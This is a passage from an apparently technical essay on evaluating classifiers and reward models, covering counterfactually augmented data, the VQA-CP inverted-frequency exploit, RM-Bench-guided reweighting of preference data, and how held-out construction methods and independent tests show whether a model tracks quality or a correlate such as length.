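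All these tests came from SNLI itself or from the same crowd-editing procedure as the training data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) tested whether the benefit carried over to other natural language inference data. Models trained with the revised items generalized no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary SNLI data, and the revisions sometimes made them less robust to challenge examples.

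### Why unedited features go unlearned

Joshi and He (2022) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Most sentences contain several features a worker could change to flip the label, but a minimal edit changes only one. The others stay the same while the label changes, so the model learns to treat them as irrelevant.

The conference talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives a toy example. The original data are "The book is good", which is positive, and "The movie is boring", which is negative. The edited versions are "The book is not good" and "The movie is fascinating". A simple classifier that adds up one weight per word initially gives "book" a positive weight and "movie" a negative one. With the edits included, both weights drop to zero, as intended. But the weight on "good" also drops to zero, because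 the word now appears in one positive and one negative review.

The mathematics is the same in a linear model. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $x$ be a feature that the worker leaves alone. The original item contributes $yx$ to the association between feature and label, and the edited item contributes

$$(-y)\,x = -yx,$$

so each pair contributes zero. This happens whether $x$ is a spurious cue or a good reason for the label. Joshi and He prove that a model trained on such pairs can do worse than one trained on ordinary data if the edited features carry too little information.

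For example, suppose a model has three features, each with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The first two are genuine signs of the label $y$, with averages of $0.5y$ and $y$. The third is a spurious cue that also averages $y$ in training but has no connection to the label in the test. A model trained on ordinary data uses all three and scores about 80% on the test. If workers edit only the first feature, the trained model uses only that one and scores 69%. If they edit both genuine features, it scores 87%. Both kinds of editing stop the model from relying on the spurious cue, but only editing both genuine features raises its score above that of the model trained on ordinary data.

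To test this, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI revisions into types. *Lexical* edits replace a few words with others of the same part of speech, *insertions* only add words, and *phrase replacements* change a short phrase without affecting the structure of the rest of the sentence. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original items and 700 edits of one type, and compared it with a model trained on a similar number of ordinary items. Each figure is an average over five runs.

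| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by about 4 points and lowered it on negations by about 14. Training on lexical edits improved accuracy only on lexical edits. Training on phrase replacements worked better for types of edit not seen in training, probably because the category is broad enough to include many of the other changes. Some of these averages varied by as much as five points between runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

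The damage also depended on the share of edits in the training data. When edits of one type made up only 10% of a set of 7,000 items, the models were still best on that type, but only slightly, and they were no longer consistently worse than the baseline on the others. If developers add a few test-like pairs to a large training mixture, the reward model may therefore lose little elsewhere, although its test score would still be somewhat inflated.

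### How edits can strengthen a correlate

Crowd workers have habits when they edit items, as they do when they write them, and those habits can strengthen a correlate that was already there. Among SNLI items with a negation word in the hypothesis, the share labeled contradictions rose from 0.52 in the original data to 0.66 in the counterfactual data, according to He's talk. A likely reason is that adding "not" is an easy way to turn a true sentence into a false one. Among items where the hypothesis reused more than 90% of its words from the premise, the share labeled entailments rose from 0.66 to 0.77.

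Joshi and He found that models trained on the edited data relied more on negation than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On the stress test that adds "and false is not true", the models trained on edited data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for the others. On MNLI items that contained a negation but were not contradictions, they scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3%. Both kinds of model scored below 10% on the HANS items where word overlap gives the wrong answer.

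On this same stress test, 100 examples containing the test's own phrase had nearly closed the gap for an older model, whereas edits that used negation in ordinary ways lowered the score. The edits were meant to reduce reliance on spurious cues in general, but they strengthened the negation cue. Their collectors could have noticed this only by counting negation words by label, as in the audits described earlier.

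### Cases where the benefit carried over

The evidence is more favorable for sentiment. *Explaining the efficacy of counterfactually augmented data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) reports that models trained on original and revised texts appear to rely less on irrelevant words and to generalize better to other domains. In follow-up experiments, adding noise to the words that workers had edited hurt performance more than adding it elsewhere, which suggests that the edits mark words that matter. Sentiment may be easier partly because a film review gives a worker many places to change the verdict, so a single revision can cover several of the features that matter, while an SNLI sentence often needs only one new word.

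A greater variety of edits also helped within SNLI. Joshi and He increased the number of edit types in the training set while keeping its size at 1,400 items. Accuracy on MNLI, a separately collected dataset, rose as they added types, and with all the types included it was higher than after training on ordinary SNLI items.

This advantage disappeared beyond about 2,000 items, when ordinary SNLI data gave better results on MNLI. Further edits probably repeated the kinds of change already present, while each ordinary item could still add something new. The benefit also depended on the model. In one comparison, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edited data and 59.7% after ordinary data, but RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% after edited data and 73.8% after ordinary data. These results help explain why Huang, Liu and Bowman found no improvement, although smaller experiments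 had shown one.

In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, training on one type of edit sometimes improved accuracy on types absent from training. When Joshi and He used lexical edits for 683 of 9,427 training examples, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 77.4% on lexical edits, from 61.0% to 70.8% on changed quantities, and from 57.1% to 66.8% on insertions. Training on negations helped less and slightly reduced accuracy on lexical edits. But these tests all used edited questions from the same project, and adding more edited data made results worse on questions from a separate reading-comprehension dataset.

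Other researchers have tried to make the edits more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) replaced minimal edits with looser rewrites by a language model and reported better generalization in sentiment classification in some settings.

Ordinary data can supply varied counterexamples too. He describes experiments with a test called PAWS, in which reordering the words of a question changes its meaning, as when "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" becomes "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The ordinary training data, pairs of questions from the website Quora, contained only 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. Also training BERT on related tasks raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing the counterexamples from the Quora data then lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, while removing random Quora pairs lowered it by only 1.6. The model therefore learned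 something from a few natural examples that helped on a test built differently, although 45.9% is still poor for a yes-or-no task.

Varied training data may not be enough when the correlated cue itself affects the right answer. "Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?" distinguishes irrelevant cues, such as the title of a film in a review, from necessary ones, such as the word "not", which affect the answer but do not determine it. In one experiment, researchers trained RoBERTa on items with high word overlap, balanced so that overlap no longer predicted the label. The model still did much worse on items with low overlap. A similar experiment with an irrelevant cue, added exclamation marks, showed no such problem. Length is probably somewhere between an irrelevant cue and a necessary one, so training a reward model on pairs that make length uninformative could work well against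 padding but still leave the model poor at judging when an answer needs more detail.

### Exploiting the construction of VQA-CP

A model can also benefit from the way a test was built without training on any test-like items, as long as the researchers know how the test differs from the training data. The best-documented case is in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image.

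Many answers in the standard dataset, VQA v2, are easy to guess from the first few words of the question. For example, most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes". VQA-CP splits the data differently and is designed to make such guesses fail. The questions are sorted into 65 types by their opening words, and all items with the same type and answer go together into either training or testing. As a result, an answer that is common for one type of question in training is usually rare for that type in the test.

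Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, noticed that the frequencies in the two halves are roughly the inverse of each other. Suppose "yes" is correct for a share $p$ of some type of question in training and $1-p$ in the test. A program that guesses "yes" with probability $1-p$, without looking at the image, will be right on the test with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

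With $p = 0.9$, this is 82%. A program that guesses at the training frequencies would get only 18%.

The comparison included both kinds of guessing and some simple changes to a standard model. One change replaced the model's highest-scoring answer with its second-highest. Another added a training penalty that lowered the correct answer's score whenever the question appeared with an unrelated image. The first column of figures covers items held out from the training data.

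| Method | Yes/no, held out | Yes/no, test | Numbers, test | Other answers, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at training frequencies | 70.1 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Guess at inverted frequencies | 55.4 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Standard model | 79.5 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| Standard model, second choice | 44.1 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| Standard model, strong image penalty | 64.2 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
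| Best earlier method overall | not given | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |

On yes-or-no and number questions, inverted guessing beat every earlier method that Teney and colleagues compared. The strong image penalty gave the best overall test score, 55.4% against 52.0% for the best earlier method. But it hardly changed accuracy on the remaining questions, where guessing does not work, and it lowered overall accuracy on held-out training items from 64.7% to 54.2%. The model had mostly learned to avoid the answers that were common in training.

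Most published methods relied on this relationship between training and test answers, some unintentionally. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so researchers often chose settings by their test scores, which were higher for settings that inverted the answers. They then checked ordinary performance by retraining on VQA v2. Opposite answers are about equally common there, so inverting the frequencies does little harm. The inverted guesser scored 64.1% on the yes-or-no questions in VQA v2 and the normal one scored 65.6%, so the check did not reveal the problem.

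Teney and colleagues call this a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They still consider VQA-CP useful, and recommend testing the same trained model on both the changed and the ordinary distribution. With a weaker image penalty, accuracy on the remaining questions rose by two points on the test and fell by about two on held-out data, which they take to indicate some real improvement.

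The Easy score on RM-Bench provides a similar check. A reward model that had simply learned to prefer the plainer answer would look perfect if its developers reported only the Hard score.

### Reweighting training data with RM-Bench

The most recent example uses RM-Bench itself. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs from the public Skywork dataset. They then estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits. To do this, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the model and measured how the loss on the pair varied with the loss on each split across these copies.

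They then chose a desired change in the three losses, higher on Easy and lower on Normal and Hard, and solved for the training weights that should produce it. About 5.3% of the pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They then retrained the model on the reweighted data. They never trained on RM-Bench items, but the test determined how much each training pair counted and, for the swapped pairs, which answer was treated as better.

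Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Normal accuracy fell by 1.5, so the overall average barely changed. A second version used 15 losses, one for each split in each of five prompt categories.

| Category | Easy: before | Easy: 3 losses | Easy: 15 losses | Hard: before | Hard: 3 losses | Hard: 15 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 65.5 | 88.5 | 29.9 | 65.9 | 42.0 |
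| Code | 73.0 | 73.2 | 70.9 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 31.2 |
| Math | 88.7 | 77.3 | 71.5 | 21.4 | 35.2 | 44.1 |
| Safety: should refuse | 99.1 | 92.8 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 99.8 | 97.7 |
| Safety: should answer | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 | 74.9 | 89.1 | 84.7 |
| Overall | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |

Suppose the evidence for the right answer has a content part $c$ and a style part $s$, with normally distributed noise, so that Easy accuracy is $\Phi(c+s)$ and Hard accuracy is $\Phi(c-s)$. The overall scores then give $c = 0.48$ and $s = 0.67$ before the reweighting, and $c = 0.40$ and $s = 0.23$ after the three-loss version. In this model, the influence of style on RM-Bench fell by about two-thirds, and the ability to recognize the better content did not improve.

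Results differed widely between categories, which the averages don't show. In code, the gap between Easy and Hard did not change. In chat, the gap disappeared, but Normal accuracy was 74.3%, well above the 65.5% and 65.9% on the other two splits. Style differences therefore probably still affected the model's scores, favoring the elaborate answer in some pairs and the plain one in others.

The worst side effect was a drop from 96.3% to 52.2% on prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The right response to these prompts is usually long, and the wrong one is a short refusal. Wang and colleagues traced the drop largely to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a refusal less than half as long. The reweighting had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and reversed the preference in 27% of them.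 Resetting their weights to 1 undid about two-thirds of the drop without reducing the gain on Hard. A method guided by one test can thus treat ordinary counterexamples to a length bias as part of the bias.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by only 1.4 points with the three-loss version and 4.3 with the 15-loss version. The smaller drop is good evidence that the reweighting did little general damage, but it does not show that the repair extends beyond RM-Bench. RewardBench 2 does not hold quality constant while changing length, so it is not a second test that separates the two. A model that rewards length less could even gain accuracy on the Focus subset for the wrong reason, because the audit described earlier found that long responses there were usually the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues also consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their targets, and say that it therefore served as a validation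 set.

Other results support a broader repair. Weights based only on length did much worse. They overcorrected, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score far more. So the method had captured more than answer length. The weights calculated for the 9B model also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 on a larger one, though by only 2.8 on a Llama model. This suggests that the weights reflect a property of the training data that affects related models. But the gains were again on RM-Bench and came with matching losses on Easy.

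A comparison in the same paper gives a rough idea of how much access to the test can raise accuracy. SteerRM (Sun et al., 2026) suppresses features inside a reward model that respond to formatting. It raised one Skywork model's Hard accuracy by 9.2 points when Sun and colleagues identified the features from separately written pairs, and by 13.2 points when they used samples from RM-Bench. The extra four points may come partly from better examples of formatting in general and partly from features specific to how GPT-4o writes and rewrites the answers in RM-Bench.

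An informative next step would be to run the reweighted model on Fein and colleagues' padded math solutions, which vary length by another method. If the model scored padded and concise solutions about equally, the repair would extend beyond GPT-4o's summaries. If it scored the padded ones lower, the reweighting would have replaced one length bias with another.

### Questions to ask about a pass

Evaluators first need to find out whether the model's developers trained it on items made the same way as the test's. With instructions like those behind RM-Bench, a developer could generate thousands of training pairs without copying any test items. The usual search for leaked test questions would find nothing, so a statement that the training data contain no RM-Bench prompts does not rule out such training.

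An outsider can sometimes check how much a model's score depends on training data built like the test. Each pair in the Skywork data is labeled with its source dataset. Using these labels, Wang and colleagues found that the reweighting gave above-average weight to pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter style bias. Anyone with enough computing power could train the model with and without those pairs and compare the Hard scores. Repeating the comparison on test items built differently would show whether the benefit is specific to RM-Bench.

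Developers can also use a test to choose training weights, settings or the final version of a model, as happened with VQA-CP. Outsiders cannot detect this from the training data, and often only the developers know about it, but outsiders can look for its effects. A higher Hard score with a lower Easy score, or a loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, suggests that the model has learned to go against the correlate. The absence of such losses is weaker evidence that the model was not fitted to the test, because a model can learn a regularity of the test without these losses, as the model that ignores an added phrase does.

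Data built like the test can also influence a chatbot indirectly, even if its developers never used the test. The reward model that scored the chatbot's answers may have been trained on such data, or another model may have generated its synthetic training examples from similar instructions. To check, an outsider would need to know which reward model and which generating model the developers used, and how they trained or prompted each one.

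The best reward model in a comparison that Wang and colleagues reproduce was trained on 40 million preference pairs and clearly passes RM-Bench, scoring 97.6% on Easy, 96.9% on Normal and 93.5% on Hard. It may have learned to judge content in any style, which is more plausible after training on such a large and varied set than after training on a few thousand edits of one kind. But some of its success may also come from training pairs that resemble RM-Bench, and we can't tell from the three scores how much those pairs contributed.

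If nobody outside the company can find out whether a model was trained on data built like the test, a tester should include that possibility among the explanations for a pass. In the earlier worked example, quality had a prior of 0.30. Suppose the tester now divides this into 0.20 for a model that tracks quality in general and 0.10 for one that learned to track it only on items built like the test. Both have the same chance of passing, so the posterior of 0.48 divides into 0.32 and 0.16, and the odds between them remain two to one.

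## Holding out the way the test was built

Testers usually check for memorization by giving the model new items. This check is weak if the same procedure produced the training items and the new ones, because any regularity the procedure creates will appear in both.

In RewardBench's math pairs, the right answer always gives its result in a LaTeX box, and the wrong answer always gives it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model that just preferred boxes would get every pair right, including new pairs made the same way. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats, and in one case accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. To catch a rule like this, a tester has to change how the items are made.

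### What a tester can hold out

The options below run roughly from weakest to strongest, and each row assumes that everything in the rows above it is new as well.

| New in the test | A rival rule that could still pass |
|---|---|
| Items | Respond to the fixed wording of a template |
| Templates | Respond to a habit that all the templates share, such as making a sentence false by deleting a phrase |
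| Source texts | Respond to the habits of the editors or of the model that wrote the answers |
| Editors or generating model | Respond to a side effect of their instructions, such as errors that always come in the last sentence |
| The whole construction method | Respond to a correlate that both methods leave in place |

Testing a model on new items can reveal almost nothing about whether it tracks the intended target if the items come from the same source as the training data. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of an archive of time-series datasets, lists a dataset in which the training and test heartbeats come from a single patient's recording. A classifier could do well by learning the peculiarities of that patient's heart, and testing it on more beats from the same recording would not reveal this.

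A generating model's habits remain in its writing even when the source texts are new. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a response. It was right on 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for guessing. For four smaller models, classifiers trained on responses to one collection of prompts were still 88 to 99% accurate on responses to other collections. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the text. This matters for reward models because Fein and colleagues found that some of them score text by how closely it resembles a particular model's writing.

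In the same experiments, classifiers could hardly tell apart responses that one model wrote under different sampling settings, reaching at most 59.6% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. They identified which of four sizes of the same Qwen model wrote a response 59.8% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. These results suggest that a tester who needs a different generating model should choose one from another family, since a new temperature setting changes the responses very little.

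### How the conclusion changed in an early experiment

*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) extended the fine-tuning method of Liu, Schwartz and Smith to find out whether a model that closes the gap on a challenge set has learned the phenomenon or only the dataset.

One phenomenon the researchers studied was dative alternation, in which "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him" mean the same thing. They took sentences of this kind from MNLI, replaced at least four phrases in each with blanks, and had crowd workers suggest ways to fill them. This gave 28 templates and about 91,000 inference items. In one item, the premise is that some allies have promised to "lend Italy some of their land". This entails that they have promised to "lend some of their land to Italy", and the researchers labeled "lend Italy" a contradiction.

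A version of BERT trained on MNLI answered "it follows" almost every time, so it got 99.9% of the entailments right but only 2.3% of the contradictions. Rozen and colleagues fine-tuned it on up to 4,000 of their own examples and tested it on templates not used in training. Accuracy on contradictions rose from about 0% to 90%, with little loss on MNLI. By the standard of Liu, Schwartz and Smith, the original training data had simply lacked examples of the phenomenon.

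The researchers then sorted the templates by sentence length and how deeply the verb was embedded. Every model did well on simple sentences, but models trained on simple sentences did worse on complex ones than models trained on complex sentences. Changing the main verb to one absent from training made little difference. The models had learned something more general than particular verbs, but could not apply it fully to more complicated sentences.

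The second phenomenon was numerical comparison, such as recognizing that "more than 7 years" entails "more than 2 years". With numbers from 2 to 999 in both training and test data, BERT learned to handle unseen templates after about 10,000 examples. But when the researchers trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. Sentence complexity mattered much less here, with a gap of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples.

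Rozen and colleagues suggest that the model had mostly memorized pairs of numbers, and conclude that it has an inherent weakness. Memorization is plausible for the narrow range, because the numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs and 20,000 examples could show the model each pair many times. But the numbers from 2 to 999 form almost a million pairs, so a model that succeeded after 10,000 examples must have learned something more general, perhaps roughly where each number ranks. The experiment shows that training on 20 numbers does not teach comparison in general, but it is weaker evidence that BERT could not learn comparison from more varied numbers.

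The number test exposed a failure that the tests with unseen templates had missed, even though it reused the training templates and so should have been the weaker check according to the table above. Whether a test catches such a failure depends mostly on whether it changes the feature that the model relies on.

The 90% score on unseen dative templates could also come from a simple rule. In the example about Italy, the contradiction is the first sentence with its final phrase cut off, while the entailed sentences are formed differently. All the templates produce contradictions by removing the same part of the sentence. A model could learn to detect that deletion without understanding who lends what to whom, and testing it on new templates of this kind would not reveal the difference.

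### Recent tests on changes absent from training

The study that found the box artifact also tested whether a repair extends to other kinds of change. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores, by minimizing the average of

$$(r(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2,$$

where $s$ is the human rating and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. They then altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as adding typos, surrounding the text with quotation marks or renaming variables in code. Only paraphrasing had been part of the training. The last two columns give the average loss of accuracy under the other changes.

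| Subset | Original pairs: standard | Original pairs: paraphrase-trained | Altered pairs: standard | Altered pairs: paraphrase-trained | Loss, unseen changes: standard | Loss, unseen changes: paraphrase-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 | 17.1 | 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 | 21.9 | 16.6 |

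Wu and colleagues emphasize that the training roughly halved the loss on Chat Hard. But the loss is accuracy on the original pairs minus accuracy on the altered ones, so it also shrinks when a model does worse on the originals. On Chat Hard, the trained model's accuracy was 4.2 points lower on the original pairs and 3.6 points higher on the altered ones, so more than half of the improvement came from doing worse on the originals. In Safety, the loss shrank even though accuracy on the altered pairs fell. The gains of 3 to 4 points on altered pairs in the other subsets are better evidence that the repair carried over.

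Leaving out one type of change at a time gives a more direct comparison. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained classifiers to identify which language model had written a text about financial risk, even after a second model had rewritten it. The error rate was below 1% when the training data included all four types of rewriting. When Armstrong left one type out, the error rate on that type averaged 4.3%, and it reached 16.6% for rewrites that imitated company filings.

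Transfer was less reliable for a tool that corrects language models used as judges. The tool is a small model trained to spot four biases in a judge's decision, including preferences for longer answers and for the answer listed first. It sends the judge feedback, and the judge decides again. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the tool with three judges on three biases absent from its training.

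The tool made all three judges more accurate with fake citations, but with confident wording and elaborate formatting it made them less accurate in five of six cases and had no effect in the other. These losses were 1.0 to 2.6 points on 500 items, so some could be noise. The tool also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers changed, even though answer order was one of the biases in its training. Unfamiliarity with the new biases therefore can't be the whole explanation.

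### Comparing gains within and across methods

A developer can measure how far a repair extends by building several test sets for the same correlate and training on them in turn. If the correlate is length, people could edit answers for the first set, templates could generate the second, and a language model could rewrite answers for the third. Each set should have its own source prompts and be split into a training part and a test part.

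The developer scores the starting model on all the test parts, then trains a separate copy on the same number of pairs from each training part and scores every copy on every test part. Training copies on two methods at once and testing them on the third is also worthwhile, since a copy may learn a more general rule from varied data. With only two methods, poor transfer could be due to one odd test set. A third method helps to show whether it is, and can also be kept for the final test while the developer uses another to choose settings. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* notes that a validation set taken from the training data cannot be used to choose settings in this way, because it does not reflect the changed conditions.

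Here are some invented results.

| Copy trained on | Human-edited test | Template test | Model-rewritten test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added data | 55 | 52 | 58 |
| Human edits | **90** | 60 | 61 |
| Templates | 57 | **98** | 59 |
| Model rewrites | 70 | 58 | **88** |

Training on human edits raises accuracy by 35 points on the human-edited test, 8 on the template test and 3 on the model-rewritten test. The average gain on the two methods not used for training is 5.5 points, which is 16% of the gain on the method used for training. The same ratio is 35% for training on model rewrites and only 3% for training on templates, although templates have the highest score in the table, 98.

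The 16% is a rough guide and does not mean 16% of the repair is genuine. Part of any gain may come from having more training data, so the developer should also train a copy on the same number of ordinary pairs and subtract its gains. Small gains may also be noise. Suppose 8% of pairs on a 500-pair test change from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. The net gain is 3 points with a standard error of 1.6, so it could be luck. Different training seeds add more variation.

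The table also shows how much there was to gain on each test. Training on model rewrites adds 30 points on the model-rewritten test, so training on human edits yields only a tenth of the possible gain there. Without that comparison, a result can look better than it is. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) trained a detector on text from one GPT model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector scored 0.277 on that model's text and between 0.233 and 0.376 on text from four other models. The paper concludes that the detector had not learned patterns specific to one model. The result is encouraging, but the other texts may have been easier. Comparing the detector with ones trained on each of those texts would show whether they were.

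In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) made this kind of comparison with two multiple-choice tests of gender stereotypes in models that take spoken input. They trained one model, Qwen2-Audio, to choose the answer that goes against the stereotype. After training on the first test, the model chose that answer for nearly every item on that test. On the second test, the share of such answers rose from 27 to 53% for male voices but only from 23 to 25% for female voices. The average gain on the second test was about 27% of the gain on the first. Training on the second test instead raised the share on the first by 9 points for male voices and lowered it by 1 point for female voices.

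A developer should repeat the comparison for each model family. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to detect one bias, then tested them on others. When transferred among four related biases, the classifiers scored an average of 0.79 in a Qwen model but 0.55 in a Llama model (chance is 0.5).

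### Who builds the held-out set and who may see it

Developers who build their own held-out set are likely to use the same generating model and similar instructions as they used for the training set. Having an outside team build it makes this less likely, but only if the team chooses its materials independently. Outsiders can also have an interest in the result. Yin and colleagues, for example, built the three new tests on which the trained tool did poorly and their own prompting methods mostly did well.

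Developers who know how a test was built can fit a model to that method, as happened with VQA-CP, which is a reason to keep the method private as well as the items. But secrecy prevents outsiders from finding faults in the test. Wu and colleagues could discover the boxed answers in RewardBench because the pairs were public. If the pairs had been private, a preference for boxes might still be mistaken for skill at math.

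One compromise is to give independent auditors full access while the test is in use, and to publish the items and method when a new test replaces it. The auditors can check labels and run partial-input baselines. The test's owner can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files at the start, so others can later confirm that nobody changed them.

Even a private test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers learn something from every reported score. Suppose a developer submits 16 equally good versions of a reward model to a 500-pair test and reports the best score. If the versions make unrelated mistakes and their true accuracy is about 61%, that score will be almost 4 points too high on average, which is more than the 3-point gain in the example above. Limiting submissions slows the problem, and replacing the test removes it.

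New items may not be enough, however. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) generates fresh arithmetic problems at the time of testing, using nine changes to the usual rules, such as making "+" mean multiplication. Most models' scores are stable across random seeds, so results remain comparable when the problems change. A new seed protects against memorized answers, but a model could still be trained on the nine types of change. When the researchers fine-tuned models on such problems, performance improved modestly on the types they had trained on and hardly at all on most others. Test designers therefore also need to replace the types occasionally.

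### How to read a failure

A low score on the held-out method does not by itself show that the model follows a rival rule, because the new items may be harder, their format may be unfamiliar, or their labels may be wrong.

| Possible cause | What to do | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival rule | Vary the correlate within the held-out set, keeping the questions and format the same | Accuracy is high when the correlate favors the right answer and low when it favors the wrong one |
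| Harder items | Give the items to people, and train a copy of the model on this method | Both do badly |
| Unfamiliar format | Put items the model already gets right into the new format | Accuracy falls on those too |
| Bad labels | Have people label the items without seeing the original labels | They often disagree with the labels, and accuracy rises when disputed items are removed |

In the invented example, the copy trained on human edits scored 61% on the model-rewritten test. If it scored 85% on pairs where the right answer was longer and 37% on pairs where the right answer was shorter, it would still be relying on length. Scores of 62% and 60% would suggest one of the other causes or a different correlate. The items are learnable, because the copy trained on model rewrites reached 88%. But that copy could have learned systematic labeling errors, so its score does not show that the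 labels are right.

The test needs items where the correlate points to the right answer as well as items where it points to the wrong one. In the new tests by Yin and colleagues, the wrong answer always has the confident wording or elaborate formatting, so a model that had learned to distrust confidence would do very well. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) reports this kind of reversal in models trained only on items whose cue pointed to the wrong answer. They did well on similar items but worse when the cue pointed to the right answer.

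Reading the model's responses can reveal a problem with format. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues trained another speech model, LLaMA-Omni, to choose the neutral answer on one test. On the second test, it often answered "D: None of the above", although the instructions offered only three options. It seems to have learned to decline the options instead of judging them. Format errors can also look like errors of reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes a model trained on two-step problems that padded its answer to a one-step problem to the length of a two-step answer.

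When a model labels single items instead of comparing pairs, a change in how common each label is can also lower its score. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) compares five collections of facial-expression data, and one facial movement is present in 59% of one collection but 1% of another. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, matches the label proportions before comparing scores, to separate this effect from a real loss of ability to tell the classes apart.

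Small checks give limited reassurance that labels are correct. Yin and colleagues examined 50 items for each new bias and confirmed that the rewriting had preserved the facts, but finding no errors in 50 random items is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%.

### Why good transfer can still mislead

If the copy trained on human edits had scored 90, 88 and 85% on the three tests, that would be strong evidence that the repair was not specific to human editing. But it would not establish that the model tracks quality, because the three methods might share a correlate of quality. If all of them start with a correct, confident answer and insert an error, the wrong answer may tend to sound less confident in every set. Training on any one set could then teach the model to prefer confident answers, and this preference would carry over to the other two sets just as tracking quality would.

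Nominally different methods often have more in common than they seem to. Armstrong warns that all four types of rewriting belong to the same broad setup, so success on an omitted type is weak evidence of success on an entirely new one. Yin and colleagues used one Llama model and the same general procedure to build all three of their new tests. The 28 changes in reWordBench are all applied to the same RewardBench pairs, and several, such as adding quotation marks, leave the boxed answers in place.

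A developer can look for shared correlates by running partial-input baselines across methods. If a classifier that sees only the style of the responses is trained on the human-edited set and scores 70% on the other two, the sets share a stylistic correlate, which may partly explain good transfer between them.

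## Combining several independent decorrelations

A model that prefers confident answers can pass any number of tests in which confidence still correlates with quality. Passing several tests provides more evidence than passing one only if the tests are *independent*, which here means that each test excludes rival rules that the others do not.

Adding more items to a test does not provide this kind of independence, and neither does adding more tests aimed at the same correlate. Three tests that vary length in different ways would give much better evidence about length than RM-Bench does alone, but a rule based on confidence could pass all three.

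### What a second test adds

In the worked example, passing one length test raised the probability that the reward model relies mainly on quality from 0.30 to 0.48. Suppose the tester can now run either another length test, with the same chances of passing as before, or a confidence test. In the confidence test, the right answer is worded more confidently in half the pairs and the wrong answer in the other half. A model that relies on confidence has a 5% chance of passing this test. A model that relies on length has a 70% chance, because the test leaves length mostly unchanged but the added hedges make some answers longer.

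| The model mainly relies on | Prior | After one length test | After two length tests | Chance of passing the confidence test | After one length and one confidence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Length | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Confidence | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| An unlisted correlate | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

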